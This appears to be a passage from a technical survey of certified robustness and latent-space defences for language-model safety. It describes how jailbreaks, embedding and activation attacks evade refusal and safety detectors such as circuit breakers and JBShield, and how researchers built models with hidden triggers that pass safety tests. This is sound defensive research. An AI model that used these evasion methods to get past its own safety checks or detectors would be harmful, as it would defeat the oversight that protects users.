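To turn similarity into a prediction, Xia and colleagues compare the feature vector with a fixed unit vector for each possible answer, such as a caption or a class, and choose the most similar one. The boundary between the chosen answer and a rival is a hyperplane. If z = f(x) has similarity a to the chosen answer and b to the rival, and the two answers have similarity ρ to each other, then the distance from z to this hyperplane is

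m = (a − b)/√(2(1 − ρ))

This is the representation margin. Any unit vector on the boundary has a similarity of at most γ = √(1 − m²) to z. The prediction therefore cannot change while the similarity stays above γ, and the certified radius is

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2))

where m is the smallest margin over all rivals. With σ = 0.5 and S = 0.99, a margin of 0.3 gives a radius of 0.17, and a margin of 0.6 gives 0.52. Doubling the margin triples the radius here, as long as S stays the same.

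The proof doesn't require the inputs to be images. In principle, a developer could add the noise to a prompt's embeddings, average the scaled activations at layer 20 and compare the result with one "harmful" and one "benign" vector. But Xia and colleagues certify robustness only to changes in images, so their results don't cover text jailbreaks.

### Certified and attacked results

Ordinary encoders performed poorly under noise. At σ = 0.5, the average radius for keeping a similarity of 0.5 was 0.101 for CLIP, a widely used encoder that represents images and captions in the same space. Xia and colleagues raised this to 0.455 by placing a denoiser before the encoder and a small correction network after it, without retraining the encoder. The same method raised the average radius from 0.134 to 0.514 for SigLIP 2 and from 0.009 to 0.363 for EVA-CLIP, two other encoders.

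Predictions were easier to certify than similarity, because a feature vector can move far without changing the prediction. The table gives the share of images whose predictions were both correct and certified at σ = 0.5 with the additional networks. Caption retrieval means finding the right caption for a photograph among all the captions in a test set.

| Task and encoder | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
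|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, CLIP | 86.7% | 79.0% | 72.6% |
| Image classification, SigLIP 2 | 91.3% | 85.6% | 81.3% |
| Caption retrieval, CLIP | 26.8% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| Caption retrieval, SigLIP 2 | 43.9% | 10.5% | 7.1% |

Xia and colleagues attribute the weak retrieval results mainly to small margins, since many captions describe similar scenes and the closest wrong caption often matches the photograph nearly as well as the right one. But the retrieval and classification results are hard to compare directly. The classification task had only 50 classes, and the denoiser had trained on images from those classes. The retrieval photographs came from another dataset, where the encoder may have tolerated noise less well.

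Ordinary randomized smoothing with the same encoders certified similar shares of the classification images, for example 73.3% for CLIP at radius 0.5. Xia and colleagues use a lower confidence bound on p_A for that baseline but mention none for their own method, which estimates S from 10,000 noisy copies. Without a confidence bound, a radius is an estimate and may be slightly too large.

White-box attacks on the features succeeded only far beyond the certified radii. With CLIP, at most 0.8% of images had a certificate at a distance of 0.75, but the stronger of two attacks did not push the similarity below 0.5 for any image at a distance of 1. It failed for 58.2% of images at a distance of 4 and for 5.4% at a distance of 8. This gap means that either the certificate is very conservative or a better attack exists.

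Classification accuracy hardly fell under the same attacks. At a distance of 16, the stronger attack pushed the similarity below 0.5 for 99.4% of images, yet the CLIP classifier was still right 86.2% of the time. This is little evidence about worst-case accuracy, because the attack minimized similarity to the original features rather than aiming for a wrong class. An attack aimed at the nearest decision boundary could need a much smaller change to cause an error.

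Xia and colleagues also put smoothed encoders into complete models that answer questions about images. They consider certifying the text output of such models too difficult and computationally demanding, so they tested the models only with attacks. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the strongest attack reduced classification accuracy to 3.8% without smoothing and to 87.2% with it. The model gave the attacker's intended wrong class in 81% of cases without smoothing and 0.2% with it. Averaging over eight noisy copies added only 0.36 seconds per image. When the attacker could change each pixel value by twice as much, accuracy with smoothing fell to 35.2%.

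Even the smaller of these two attack budgets is far larger than the certificates cover. It allows every pixel value to change by up to 16/255, which can add up to a Euclidean distance of about 24 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The average certified radius for CLIP's predictions was 0.82.

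## What a certified radius covers in real prompts and outputs

The certificates for embeddings and activations measure an attack by how far it moves a vector, but people who write jailbreaks change words. Premise 4 holds only if the certified ball is large enough to contain the shifts those word changes cause. Premise 5 depends on what the system does with a prompt it still recognizes as harmful.

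### How far a change of wording moves a prompt

The distance between two words depends on the model's embeddings. Suppose the coordinates of every embedding have a standard deviation of 0.02, as they do in many language models at the start of training. An embedding with 4,096 coordinates then has a length of 1.28. Two unrelated embeddings are nearly perpendicular, so they are about 1.81 apart. The table compares the old and new embeddings of a 100-token prompt position by position.

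| Change to the prompt | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| Replace one token with a synonym (cosine similarity 0.8) | 0.81 |
| Replace one token with an unrelated one | 1.81 |
| Fill 20 empty positions at the end with a suffix | 8.1 |
| Misspell a word in the middle, so that it splits into more tokens | about 13 |
| Paraphrase the prompt, so that every token changes | 18.1 |

Smoothing with σ = 0.04 and 1,000 unanimous runs certified a radius of 0.098. At these vector lengths, two tokens would need a cosine similarity of 0.997 to be that close. The Lipschitz bound of 1.5 per layer gave a radius of only 0.0012. Both that radius and Thapliyal's radius of 0.0001 per coordinate are smaller than the change any typo makes on this scale. If no other token lies within the radius, the original prompt is the only one in the certified ball, so the certificate is true but doesn't cover any text attack.

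The misspelling adds tokens that push all later tokens to new positions, so a change that a reader would hardly notice alters the embeddings in half of the prompt. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that certificates from methods that perturb and reorder embeddings typically do not cover an arbitrary number of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

Added text can also move the last token's activation a long way, so measuring the attack at the layer that the safety head reads doesn't solve the problem. Attention weights sum to 1, so new tokens take weight away from the request. In the earlier example, a harmful prompt had a component of 10 along the head's direction, the threshold was 6 and benign prompts averaged 2. If we simplify by treating this component as one weighted average over the tokens, a role-play frame that draws half of the weight to tokens with a component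 of 2 lowers the average to 6. This is exactly the threshold, so the whole margin of 4 is gone even though the full request is still in the prompt.

A paraphrase can have the same effect without adding anything, because the probes that Wang and colleagues tested apparently relied largely on typical phrasing.

### Points that no text produces

The ball is also too large in one respect, because it contains embeddings and activations that no prompt produces. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts, which is too few to fill a ball in 4,096 dimensions. Even if their activations were spread evenly through a ball of radius R, nearly every point in the ball would be more than three quarters of R away from the closest activation.

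Kezins and colleagues' verifier found a "benign" point near a harmful activation, but such a point is not necessarily a jailbreak. Only an attack that produces text can confirm a real weakness.

The argument is weaker for long prompts. With 1,000 tokens, the same calculation only shows that most points are more than 7% of R from any prompt's activation, so an attacker with a long prompt might get quite close to a chosen target. Real activations also aren't spread evenly, and may be much denser in the regions that matter. Someone who runs the model on their own machine and sets the embeddings directly can reach every embedding, so the distinction no longer applies.

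### Guarantees counted in edits

A certificate can count edits directly, which avoids having to translate a distance into changes in text. The simplest version hides random tokens. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) analyses a detector that makes many copies of an input, hides each token with probability β, and classifies the copies, against an attacker who replaces d tokens.

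1. With probability β^d, the detector hides all d of them. The copy is then identical to a copy of the original prompt, so the verdict is the same.
2. In the remaining share of copies, 1 − β^d, the attacker might change every verdict.
3. If the detector flags a share p of the original's copies, it therefore flags at least p − (1 − β^d) of the attacked prompt's copies.

With β = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed share is 24% after one replacement, 5.3% after two, 0.6% after three and zero after four. A majority vote therefore can't certify even one replacement. The detector of Chen and colleagues can certify three replacements because it flags a prompt if more than 0.0046% of its copies look harmful, the same threshold as in the joint text and image certificate. Replacing tokens with random ones instead of hiding them gives almost the same guarantee when the vocabulary is large. Discrete-continuous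 smoothing refines the bound by also using the distance between the old and new embeddings.

Hiding tokens doesn't cover insertions, because the two prompts no longer have the same length. Random deletion does, since texts of different lengths can shrink to the same text. Let ψ be the probability of deleting each token. If the attacker inserts k tokens, the detector deletes all of them with probability ψ^k, and what is left is a random copy of the original. Similar reasoning gives a guaranteed share for each type of edit:

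k insertions: pψ^k

k substitutions: p − (1 − ψ^k)

k deletions: 1 − (1 − p)/ψ^k

With a deletion rate of ψ = 0.9 and p = 0.99, a majority vote withstands up to 6 insertions, 6 substitutions or 37 deletions, and any mixture of up to 6 edits. Each copy of a 100-token prompt then keeps only about 10 tokens. Covering an inserted suffix of 20 tokens would require a deletion rate of about 97%. Each copy would then keep about three of the original 100 tokens, and the detector would have to recognize the harm in nearly every copy.

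Longer texts usually tolerate more deletion, so Huang and colleagues let the deletion rate depend on length and prove a new bound for this case. On four text classification tasks, the median number of texts in the certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a 100-token text, that corresponds to only about five more substitutions, because each one multiplies the number of possible texts by more than a million.

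### Certified sizes and what they rest on

The four results below look similar, but only the guarantee of Chen and colleagues follows from a theorem and sampling alone.

| Work | Reported guarantee | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2.02 token substitutions on average | Theorem and sampling, with a very low threshold for flagging |
| *Towards Realistic Guarantees* | At least a 95% chance of stopping an attack | Failure rate fitted to known attacks |
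| *Provable Defense Framework* | 14.6 token edits on average | A formula that its own proof doesn't support |
| *CluCERT* | 1.16 to 3.51 words on average | Bound with an estimated factor |

Chen and colleagues used ordinary language models as detectors by asking them whether a request was safe. A second model repaired each noisy copy of the request before the detector classified it. On 50 harmful requests, with one million copies per request, the average radius for random replacement ranged from 1.02 tokens with Vicuna-7B to 2.02 with GPT-4o. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence.

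These radii depend strongly on the threshold. Across three detectors that read prompts with hidden tokens, the average radius was 1.64 at the default threshold, 0.89 at 1% and zero at 10%. The default has a statistical basis because if none of 100,000 noisy copies of a benign prompt looks harmful, the true share of copies that look harmful is below 0.0046% with 99% confidence. But Chen and colleagues chose and checked the threshold on the same benign prompts, so the false positive rate on other benign prompts is unknown. Computing the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs.

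The reported radius is larger, 6.41 tokens, for suffix attacks on a Llama-3-8B detector. In that experiment, the first 10 tokens of the request stayed fixed, and the noise affected only the rest of the request and 20 added padding strings. The certificate covers substitutions within this region, not a suffix of arbitrary length.

Neither radius covers long, natural-sounding jailbreaks. In one experiment, random token noise, a defence that helped against optimized suffixes, made Vicuna-7B more vulnerable to an attack that put five examples of harmful answers before the request. The attack was not tailored to the defence. The model refused 66% of these prompts without any defence, 30% when the defence hid and restored random tokens, and 16% when it replaced them at random.

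*Towards Realistic Guarantees* certifies something else: the chance that SmoothLLM stops a particular attack. It assumes that, when at least k characters of the attacker's suffix change, the attack still succeeds with probability at most ε. Each noisy copy then defeats the attack with probability at least

(1 − ε) · P(at least k suffix characters change)

In the paper's worked example, a curve fitted to attacks on Llama 2 gives a success rate of 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, where k is the number of suffix characters changed. The rate falls below 5% at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, changing 24 random characters alters at least six in the suffix about 98% of the time. Each altered copy of the prompt therefore defeats the attack with a probability of about 93%, and a vote among 10 copies does so with a probability comfortably above the 95% target.

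The arithmetic is correct, but the 5% is an average over many suffixes. It could mean that every suffix succeeds 5% of the time, or that one suffix in 20 always succeeds. In the second case, voting doesn't help against the suffixes that always succeed, so the defence fails on 5% of attacks however many copies it uses. An attacker who knows about the defence would look for these suffixes, but the threat model assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes. The result is best read as a forecast for attacks like those in the sample.

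The noise-augmented alignment framework hides all but a random share of the user's tokens and takes a majority vote, after training the model to cope with the gaps. Let ρ be the probability that a copy contains none of the attacker's r changed tokens. The framework's theorem says that the decision is safe if

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ

where p_A and p_B are the shares of votes for the winning and losing verdicts. But the proof arrives at a stricter condition:

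p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ)

The stricter condition is correct. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token is missing from 30% of the copies, so ρ = 0.3. The correct condition then requires a lead of more than 1.4, but a lead can't exceed 1, so the framework certifies no edits at this setting, although the reported average is 14.6. For two verdicts, the printed formula only ensures that at least one copy keeps the original verdict. That would be enough for a detector that raises an alarm over a single copy, but not for a majority vote.

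Even the printed formula doesn't give the reported figure, because with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence it allows at most seven edits at 70% retention. The measured attack results are good and don't depend on the theorem. The success rate of GCG on Llama-3-8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. These results are evidence about the attacks tested, but they don't establish a certified radius.

*CluCERT* replaces random words with synonyms and uses ChatGPT-3.5 to classify the result. Its average certified radius is 1.58 words for the sentiment of film reviews, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for mathematical word problems. The bound resembles the one for hidden tokens, but multiplies the possible loss of votes by a factor γ, the worst-case probability that a changed word alters the prediction. Setting γ to 1 is always safe, but *CluCERT* estimates it from the winning class's share of the votes. This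 assumes that the attacker's choice of words is roughly independent of the prediction, although an attacker would choose the words that affect it most.

This estimate has a modest effect when the vote is clear, but the synonyms may be a bigger problem. The proof requires that a replaced word leave no trace in the copy, but looking up a synonym requires the original word. If the attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the synonyms of "polite" will appear in the copies, so two copies that should be identical may differ.

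### When a larger radius would be wrong

On short requests, even a correct detector couldn't have a certified radius much larger than about two tokens. If changing two words can turn a question about bombs into one about bread, a detector that flags the request after every possible two-word change will flag some harmless questions. Chen and colleagues estimated, without independent annotators, how many tokens someone would have to change to remove the harmful meaning from each of their 50 requests. On average, the largest radius within which a request stays harmful was 2.12 tokens.

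Some certificates exceed this limit. When GPT-4o restored the hidden words, the average radius rose to 2.76, because GPT-4o sometimes filled in a harmful word where the prompt no longer contained one. In the suffix experiment, the radius becomes infinite if the noise destroys everything after the first 10 tokens. Added text then has no effect on the detector, even text that could make the whole prompt harmless, such as an instruction not to answer the question.

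The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of what an attacker does. Two edits can remove the harm from a request, while a paraphrase can change every word and leave the harm intact. No single radius around the original separates the two cases, because a ball large enough to contain the paraphrase would also contain the question about bread, which is closer.

Longer requests leave room for a larger certified radius. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the certified radius for random replacement only reached 6.62. Most of this gap comes from applying the same noise to every token, which often destroys the few words that show the request is harmful. The figures may differ for long requests that are written naturally rather than made by repetition.

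### Detection, refusal and harmless answers

Even when an attack falls inside the certified set, the proof may guarantee little about the model's answer. Chen and colleagues distinguish three properties that a developer could try to certify.

| Certified property | What the attacker can still achieve |
|---|---|
| The detector flags the prompt | Nothing on this prompt, if the system blocks it and the detector stays in place |
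| The answer doesn't begin with "sure" | A harmful answer that begins differently |
| A judge considers the full answer harmless | A harmful answer that the judge misses |

They certify only detection, because the low threshold that works for a detector would be of little use for full answers. A detector can raise an alarm over one suspicious copy in 20,000, since a false alarm leads only to a refused request. Applied to full answers, the same threshold would guarantee only that at least one in about 22,000 is harmless. A useful guarantee would need the share of harmless answers to be close to 100%, but with β = 0.25, replacing one token limits the guaranteed share to 25%, and replacing two limits it to about 6%. Random hiding therefore can't give a strong guarantee for full answers, even if every answer to the original prompt is harmless.

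Certifying only the first word is easier than certifying the whole answer, but many attacks don't need the model to begin with "sure". A model that begins with a refusal can also still comply later in the answer.

### How much harmful output remains within reach

A model's most likely answer can be a refusal even when other answers are quite likely. If a model starts to refuse with probability 70% and to comply with probability 30%, always choosing the most likely token produces a refusal every time. If a user instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, the model starts to comply in about 30% of attempts.

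Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measure this hidden probability, which they call harmful reachability.

1. From the prompt, they keep the most likely next tokens until these cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two.
2. They repeat this for each token they kept, to a depth of eight tokens, which gives at most 256 continuations.
3. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, judges which continuations are harmful, and they add up the probabilities of those.

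They applied the method to 100 harmful requests and four open models. When the models always chose the most likely token, none complied with any request. They then put the requests into 18 known jailbreak templates and recorded the highest reachability across the templates. The last column gives the share of requests for which at least one sampled answer, under any template, was harmful. This share is apparently based on 30 of the requests, with 100 answers sampled per template.

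| Model | Reachability, direct request | Reachability, best of 18 templates | Requests with a harmful sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

Models with the same attack success rate of 0% thus differed in reachability by a factor of about 100. For a request with a reachability of 0.211, ten random samples would include at least one harmful continuation 91% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for a reachability of 0.002. The templates also changed how the models ranked. The Qwen models looked much safer than Mistral on direct requests but had higher reachability under attack, so robustness at the original prompt is weak evidence of robustness at prompts further away.

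Kapoor and colleagues checked the reachability measure against full answers scored by a separate classifier. Prompts with higher reachability produced harmful answers more often, but the relationship was far from exact, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 for the four models.

One reason is that eight tokens contain little harmful content, so the judge mostly scores whether the model has begun to comply. In a separate experiment, an automated attack used reachability to guide its search. Against an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the search found at least one successful jailbreak in 73.3% of runs, but the prompt with the highest reachability succeeded in only 31.7%. A model can start to comply and still produce an answer that the judge doesn't score as a full success.

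Reachability also gives only a lower bound on the probability that the judge would call an eight-token continuation harmful, because it leaves out unlikely tokens. A guarantee of safe output needs an upper bound, which has to include everything left out. Even if the method covered 99% of the probability at every step, up to 7.7% could be missing after eight steps, nearly 40 times the value of 0.002 for Llama. The limit of two tokens can make the missing share larger. An upper bound computed this way would apply to a single prompt, whereas a certificate would need one for every prompt in the certified set.

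## Whether wider margins survive attacks aimed at them

None of the training methods that widen the gap between harmful and benign activations has a robustness certificate, so the evidence for them consists of failed attacks. A failed attack is stronger evidence when the attacker tried hard and knew about the defence.

### How the circuit-breaker result changed

In the original evaluation of circuit breakers, an attacker who could set a prompt's embeddings freely succeeded on 15.7% of requests with Mistral-7B and 9.6% with Llama-3-8B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated this test on the same models with better search settings and reached 57.2% and 51.7%. When they also collected 20 answers per request during the attack and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful, the success rate rose to 100% for both models, without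 any tuning.

The last step partly changes what the rate measures. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being harmful, 99% of requests would yield at least one harmful answer in 20. A rate of 100% therefore doesn't mean that the model usually complies. But an attacker who runs the model at home can ignore the failures, so the rate is the right measure for that attacker. The judge probably didn't inflate the rate much. Schwinn and Geisler found one error among 20 answers it had labelled harmful and three among 20 it had labelled harmless.

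This attacker can reach every embedding, so no finite margin could guarantee protection. The same attack also succeeded on every request against three models without circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler call the threat model unrealistically strong for closed models, whose users can only submit text, and consider it relevant mainly to open ones. They recommend the attack as a sanity check because an unlimited attack should nearly always succeed, so a low success rate is a reason to suspect a flaw in the search.

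### What an attack can show about a guarantee

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) again attacked the Llama model that has circuit breakers, but let the attacker move the activations at a middle layer only slightly. None of 60 harmful requests succeeded. Reported attack success rates for this model therefore include 0%, 9.6%, 51.7% and 100%, depending on the attacker's budget and skill.

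The 0% is also weak evidence that circuit breakers help, because the ordinary Llama-3-8B complied with only one of the 60 requests under the same attack.

A failed attack gives no lower bound on robustness, because it shows only that one search found nothing. Statistics can only bound the same attack's success rate on similar requests. With no successes in 60 requests, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0% to 6%. With none in 6,000, the upper end would fall below 0.1%, but a better attack might still succeed on all 6,000 requests.

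*Escaping Alignment* (2026) studies an attack that makes up to about 10,000 attempts per request. It sensibly treats the requests that withstood every attempt as censored observations, like patients who are still alive when a medical study ends. For these requests, a successful attack would take more attempts than the study allowed, but possibly only slightly more.

A successful attack is more informative than a failed one, but it refutes a guarantee only if it lies inside the certified set and violates the certified property. For example, if a defender has certified that a safety head will flag a prompt after any edit shorter than 4 at layer 20, an attack refutes that guarantee only if it makes such an edit and the head fails to flag the prompt.

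- If an edit of length 3 removes the flag, there is an error in the proof, the code or an assumption.
- If an edit of length 7 removes the flag, the certificate stands. The shortest successful edit is between 4 and 7.
- If an edit of length 3 makes the model write a harmful answer while the head still flags the prompt, the certificate also stands. Premise 5 fails, unless the system blocks flagged prompts.

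Probabilistic certificates allow for some errors. At 99.9% confidence, one successful attack inside the certified sets of 1,000 prompts would not be surprising, but ten would be strong evidence of a mistake.

The unlimited embedding attack therefore refuted a measured success rate and not a theorem.

### Defences tested by attackers who know them

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites a 2025 benchmark by Che and colleagues that rated circuit breakers the best available defence against tampering, and it combines them with latent adversarial training. The ranking is relative, so even the best defence may be easy to break.

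Latent adversarial training doesn't need examples of the prompts that trigger a failure, as *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains, so it might protect against unseen attacks. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) tested a version of it on five models. The attacker edited activations and adapted to the defense by repeating the whole search on each defended model. The attack's average success rate fell from 94.1% to 12.4%. But the training had used the same kind of edit as the attack, and the paper didn't test other adaptive attacks on activations. It also didn't measure how the defended models handled ordinary requests, so they may have become less useful.

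The results for refusal-feature training have a similar limitation. The success rates given earlier for this method and for the triplet loss come from the researchers who developed them. Yu and colleagues tested removal of the refusal feature with the same edit they had used in training. Yi and colleagues intend such removals to simulate the shifts that unknown jailbreaks cause, but a test with the same edit can't show whether they do.

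Activation consistency training trains a model to compute nearly the same activations for a disguised request as for its plain version. It addresses premise 2 by reducing how far an attack moves the activation, rather than by widening the margin. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested it with fixed jailbreak templates and with an attacker model trained from scratch against each target by reinforcement learning. The table gives attack success rates.

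| Model | Templates, before | Templates, after | Trained attacker, before | Trained attacker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 94% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 100% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 88% | 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 97% | 0% |

These are among the best results for any defence that works on activations, because each attacker trained against the defended model itself. They also show that fixed templates can greatly understate a model's vulnerability. Before the training, fixed templates succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B 12.2% of the time, while a trained attacker succeeded 94% of the time.

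The attackers were not optimal, though. Against the defended GPT-OSS-20B, the trained attacker did worse than the templates, which any attacker could have copied. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a strong attacker should at least match the templates. The low attack success rates may therefore partly reflect poor training of the attacker, because reinforcement learning had few successful attacks to reward.

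The scores of JBShield, the detector with a reported attack success rate of 0%, have also been measured under attack. The attacker knew the weights and the detector but could change only the text. *Revisiting JBShield* reports an average success rate of 46.2% over five settings on Llama-3-8B. The highest rate, 53.4%, is 47 of the 88 requests for which the search produced a candidate, or 47% of all 100 requests. Recalibrating the detector with more or fewer examples gave rates between 43.6% and 64.1%.

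JBShield flags a prompt only if its "toxic" and "jailbreak" scores both exceed their thresholds. In the strongest setting, the toxic score was below its threshold for every candidate, while the jailbreak score stayed above its own. The attack therefore evaded detection by removing only the toxic margin.

The same paper proposes a replacement that compares each prompt with the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions. It flags prompts that resemble neither ordinary harmless requests nor ordinary harmful ones. An attacker with full knowledge of this detector succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and needed 13 times as many steps. The attacker still suppressed refusal on about 95% of requests, but could rarely do so while keeping all 15 measurements looking harmless. The average run used 515 of the 600 steps allowed, so a larger budget might well raise the success rate.

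The replacement is also worse at detecting some ordinary jailbreaks. It detected 58% of PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, compared with 77% and 97% for JBShield, which had been given examples of each attack type.

| Study | Defence | Attacker's access and budget | Comparison | Success against the defence | Measured under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and Geisler | Circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B | Embeddings, no size limit, 20 answers | 9.6% in the original test | 100% | Answers |
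| Jiang and colleagues | Circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B | One layer's activations, small size limit | 2% without the defence | 0% | Answers |
| *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* | Latent adversarial training, five models | Activations, new search for each model | 94.1% without the defence | 12.4% | Answers |
| *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* | Consistency training, five models | Text, attacker trained on each model | 88–100% without the defence | 0–33% | Answers |
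| *Revisiting JBShield* | JBShield, Llama-3-8B | Text, with weights and detector known, about 40 steps | 0% in the original test | Up to 53.4% | Answers and detector scores |
| *Revisiting JBShield* | Replacement detector, Llama-3-8B | Text, with weights and detector known, up to 600 steps | 0% for the attack on JBShield | 7% | Answers and detector scores |

When a study measures only the model's answers, readers cannot tell whether a successful attack moved the activation across the boundary or left it on the harmful side and disabled the refusal.

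### Harmful answers from benign-looking activations

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that a model can produce harmful output while detectors classify its activations as benign.

This limits what premise 1 can mean, because researchers find the boundary using requests that nobody has optimized against it. Some activations on the benign side can also lead to harmful answers. In the running example, the ball of radius 4 is still certified, but an attacker may find activations outside it that the head accepts and that produce the forbidden answer. Measuring the margins of more harmful prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker will look for prompts unlike the ones measured.

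### Models that pass every test but one

Jiang and colleagues built extreme examples of models that behave safely but have a hidden weakness. They fine-tuned three small chat models to refuse harmful requests as usual, but to comply when a fixed vector is added to the activations at one middle layer. The vector is only 6% as long as a typical activation. They then tested each modified model alongside its original. One test used an attack that could make edits of the same length but wasn't given the vector.

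| Test | Gemma 2 2B, original | Gemma 2 2B, modified | Llama 3.2 3B, original | Llama 3.2 3B, modified | Qwen 2.5 3B, original | Qwen 2.5 3B, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 13% | 5% |
| Harmful answers under a bounded attack | 3% | 54% | 9% | 86% | 48% | 82% |
| Harmful answers under random edits of the same size | 1% | 0% | 5% | 1% | 12% | 7% |
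| Harmful fine-tuning steps until 80% compliance | 10 | 5 | 16.7 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

On direct requests, the modified models looked at least as safe as the originals. Probe results didn't distinguish them either, since the AUROC was almost exactly 1 on both. The bounded attack showed a clear difference between them, but random edits did not.

The probe result is less surprising than it sounds because the probe read the answer's tokens to distinguish refusals from compliant answers. The modified models still wrote refusals, so their activations resembled those of refusals.

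The results differed at the last token of the prompt, where a margin would usually be measured. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average and 1 is the average for an openly harmful version, the modified models scored 0.98 or 0.99 at the targeted layer, even on requests they then refused. An auditor would need the harmful version to construct this scale. The study therefore shows that good scores on unattacked activations don't establish distance from harmful behaviour, but a different measurement might have revealed the problem.

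A white-box attack that could only add text to the request also succeeded more often on the modified Llama (13 of 25 requests) than on the original (4 of 25). This supports using attacks on activations as a stand-in for attacks on text, at least for this model.

Ordinary training may never produce such models, and Jiang and colleagues present theirs only as proof that they can exist. They also tested four released models with safety training, and only Qwen2.5-7B had a weakness tied to a particular direction. It complied with 16 of 60 requests when they pushed its activations along its own refusal direction, and with 8 when they pushed them in a random direction.

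### Sharp directions

A margin can also mislead if the model's behaviour bends sharply near the prompt. Suppose a score is m above the threshold, its slope at the prompt is at most G in any direction, and its curvature is at most λ throughout the region. An edit of length r can then lower the score by at most

Gr + λr²/2

With m = 4 and G = 1, the certified radius is 4 if there is no curvature and 1.56 if λ = 2. A defender who measures the slope but ignores the curvature would claim a radius more than twice as large as this bound supports.

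Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured such curvature for activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They studied four behaviours, including refusal, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at three layers each. In all 36 cases the curvature depended strongly on direction, with the largest estimated value between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest.

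They also report that steering along the sharpest directions reverses the intended behaviour in every case, for 53% to 100% of inputs. That claim is weaker than the curvature result because their measure counts all inputs for which the unwanted first token ends up more likely than the wanted one, whether or not the steering caused this. Random vectors scored 60% to 86% on the same measure in most cases.

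Sharp directions worked poorly for jailbreaks. When Azizi and colleagues tried to weaken refusal with only the sharp part of a steering vector, Qwen2.5-7B fully complied with 2% of requests and answered many others incoherently, and Llama-3.1-8B refused every request. The rest of the vector, which avoids the sharp directions, weakened refusal much more.

A certificate based on a ball covers edits up to the same length in every direction, so the sharpest direction can limit its radius even if edits in that direction would produce only gibberish. A set that is narrow along the sharp directions and wide along the others might cover more of the useful attacks. The published curvatures are not enough to certify such a set, because they are averages over 12 prompts rather than upper bounds for a region.

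### Harm signals that survive a jailbreak

There is also good evidence that many successful jailbreaks leave the harm signal in place. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) paired plain requests that a model refused with jailbroken versions that it answered. They obtained 378 such pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B from about 10,000 attempts, and examined how strongly individual attention heads contributed to the refusal direction.

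The jailbreaks suppressed about 20 heads in each model, most of them in the first few layers. A similar number, mostly in layers 5 to 12, responded more strongly to jailbreaks than to plain requests. To test whether the suppressed heads matter, Yin and colleagues weakened eight of them while the models processed plain harmful requests. Llama-3-8B then complied with 95% of the requests and Llama-2-7B with 82%. Weakening about 20 random heads instead led to compliance rates of only 4% and 10%.

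On this account, premise 5 is the one that fails. The model still represents the request as harmful but no longer refuses it, so a safety head that reads the middle layers and blocks flagged requests could stop the attack. A training-free detector based on these signals performed well on ten public test sets. On one set of adversarial prompts, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.98 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.27 for Gemma-2B's own refusals.

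Jailbreaks weaken the signal but don't eliminate it. In Llama-2-7B, the average strength across heads in the middle layers fell from 0.397 for plain harmful requests to 0.222 for jailbreaks, a drop to about 56%. In Llama-3-8B, it fell from 0.0086 to 0.0062, or to about 72%. This measure ignores the sign of each head's contribution, so it isn't a margin, but it suggests that a threshold set on plain requests would be too high for many jailbreaks.

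*From Stories to Features* (2026) found that optimized suffixes shift safety-related features towards their opposites at the last token before the answer. The two results are compatible because that study shows only the four features that moved most in each model, and others may have stayed the same.

The jailbreaks in these experiments targeted the model's refusal, not the detector. Bailey and colleagues likewise found that good probes usually catch at least 90% of ordinary jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate when the attacks don't target the probes. Persistent features are therefore a reason to deploy a safety head against existing jailbreaks, but they are much weaker evidence that the head would catch attackers who know about it.

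### Do larger models resist?

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) report in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* that larger models resisted both activation-guided attacks and ordinary suffix attacks at a limited compute budget, but their experiments support only part of this claim.

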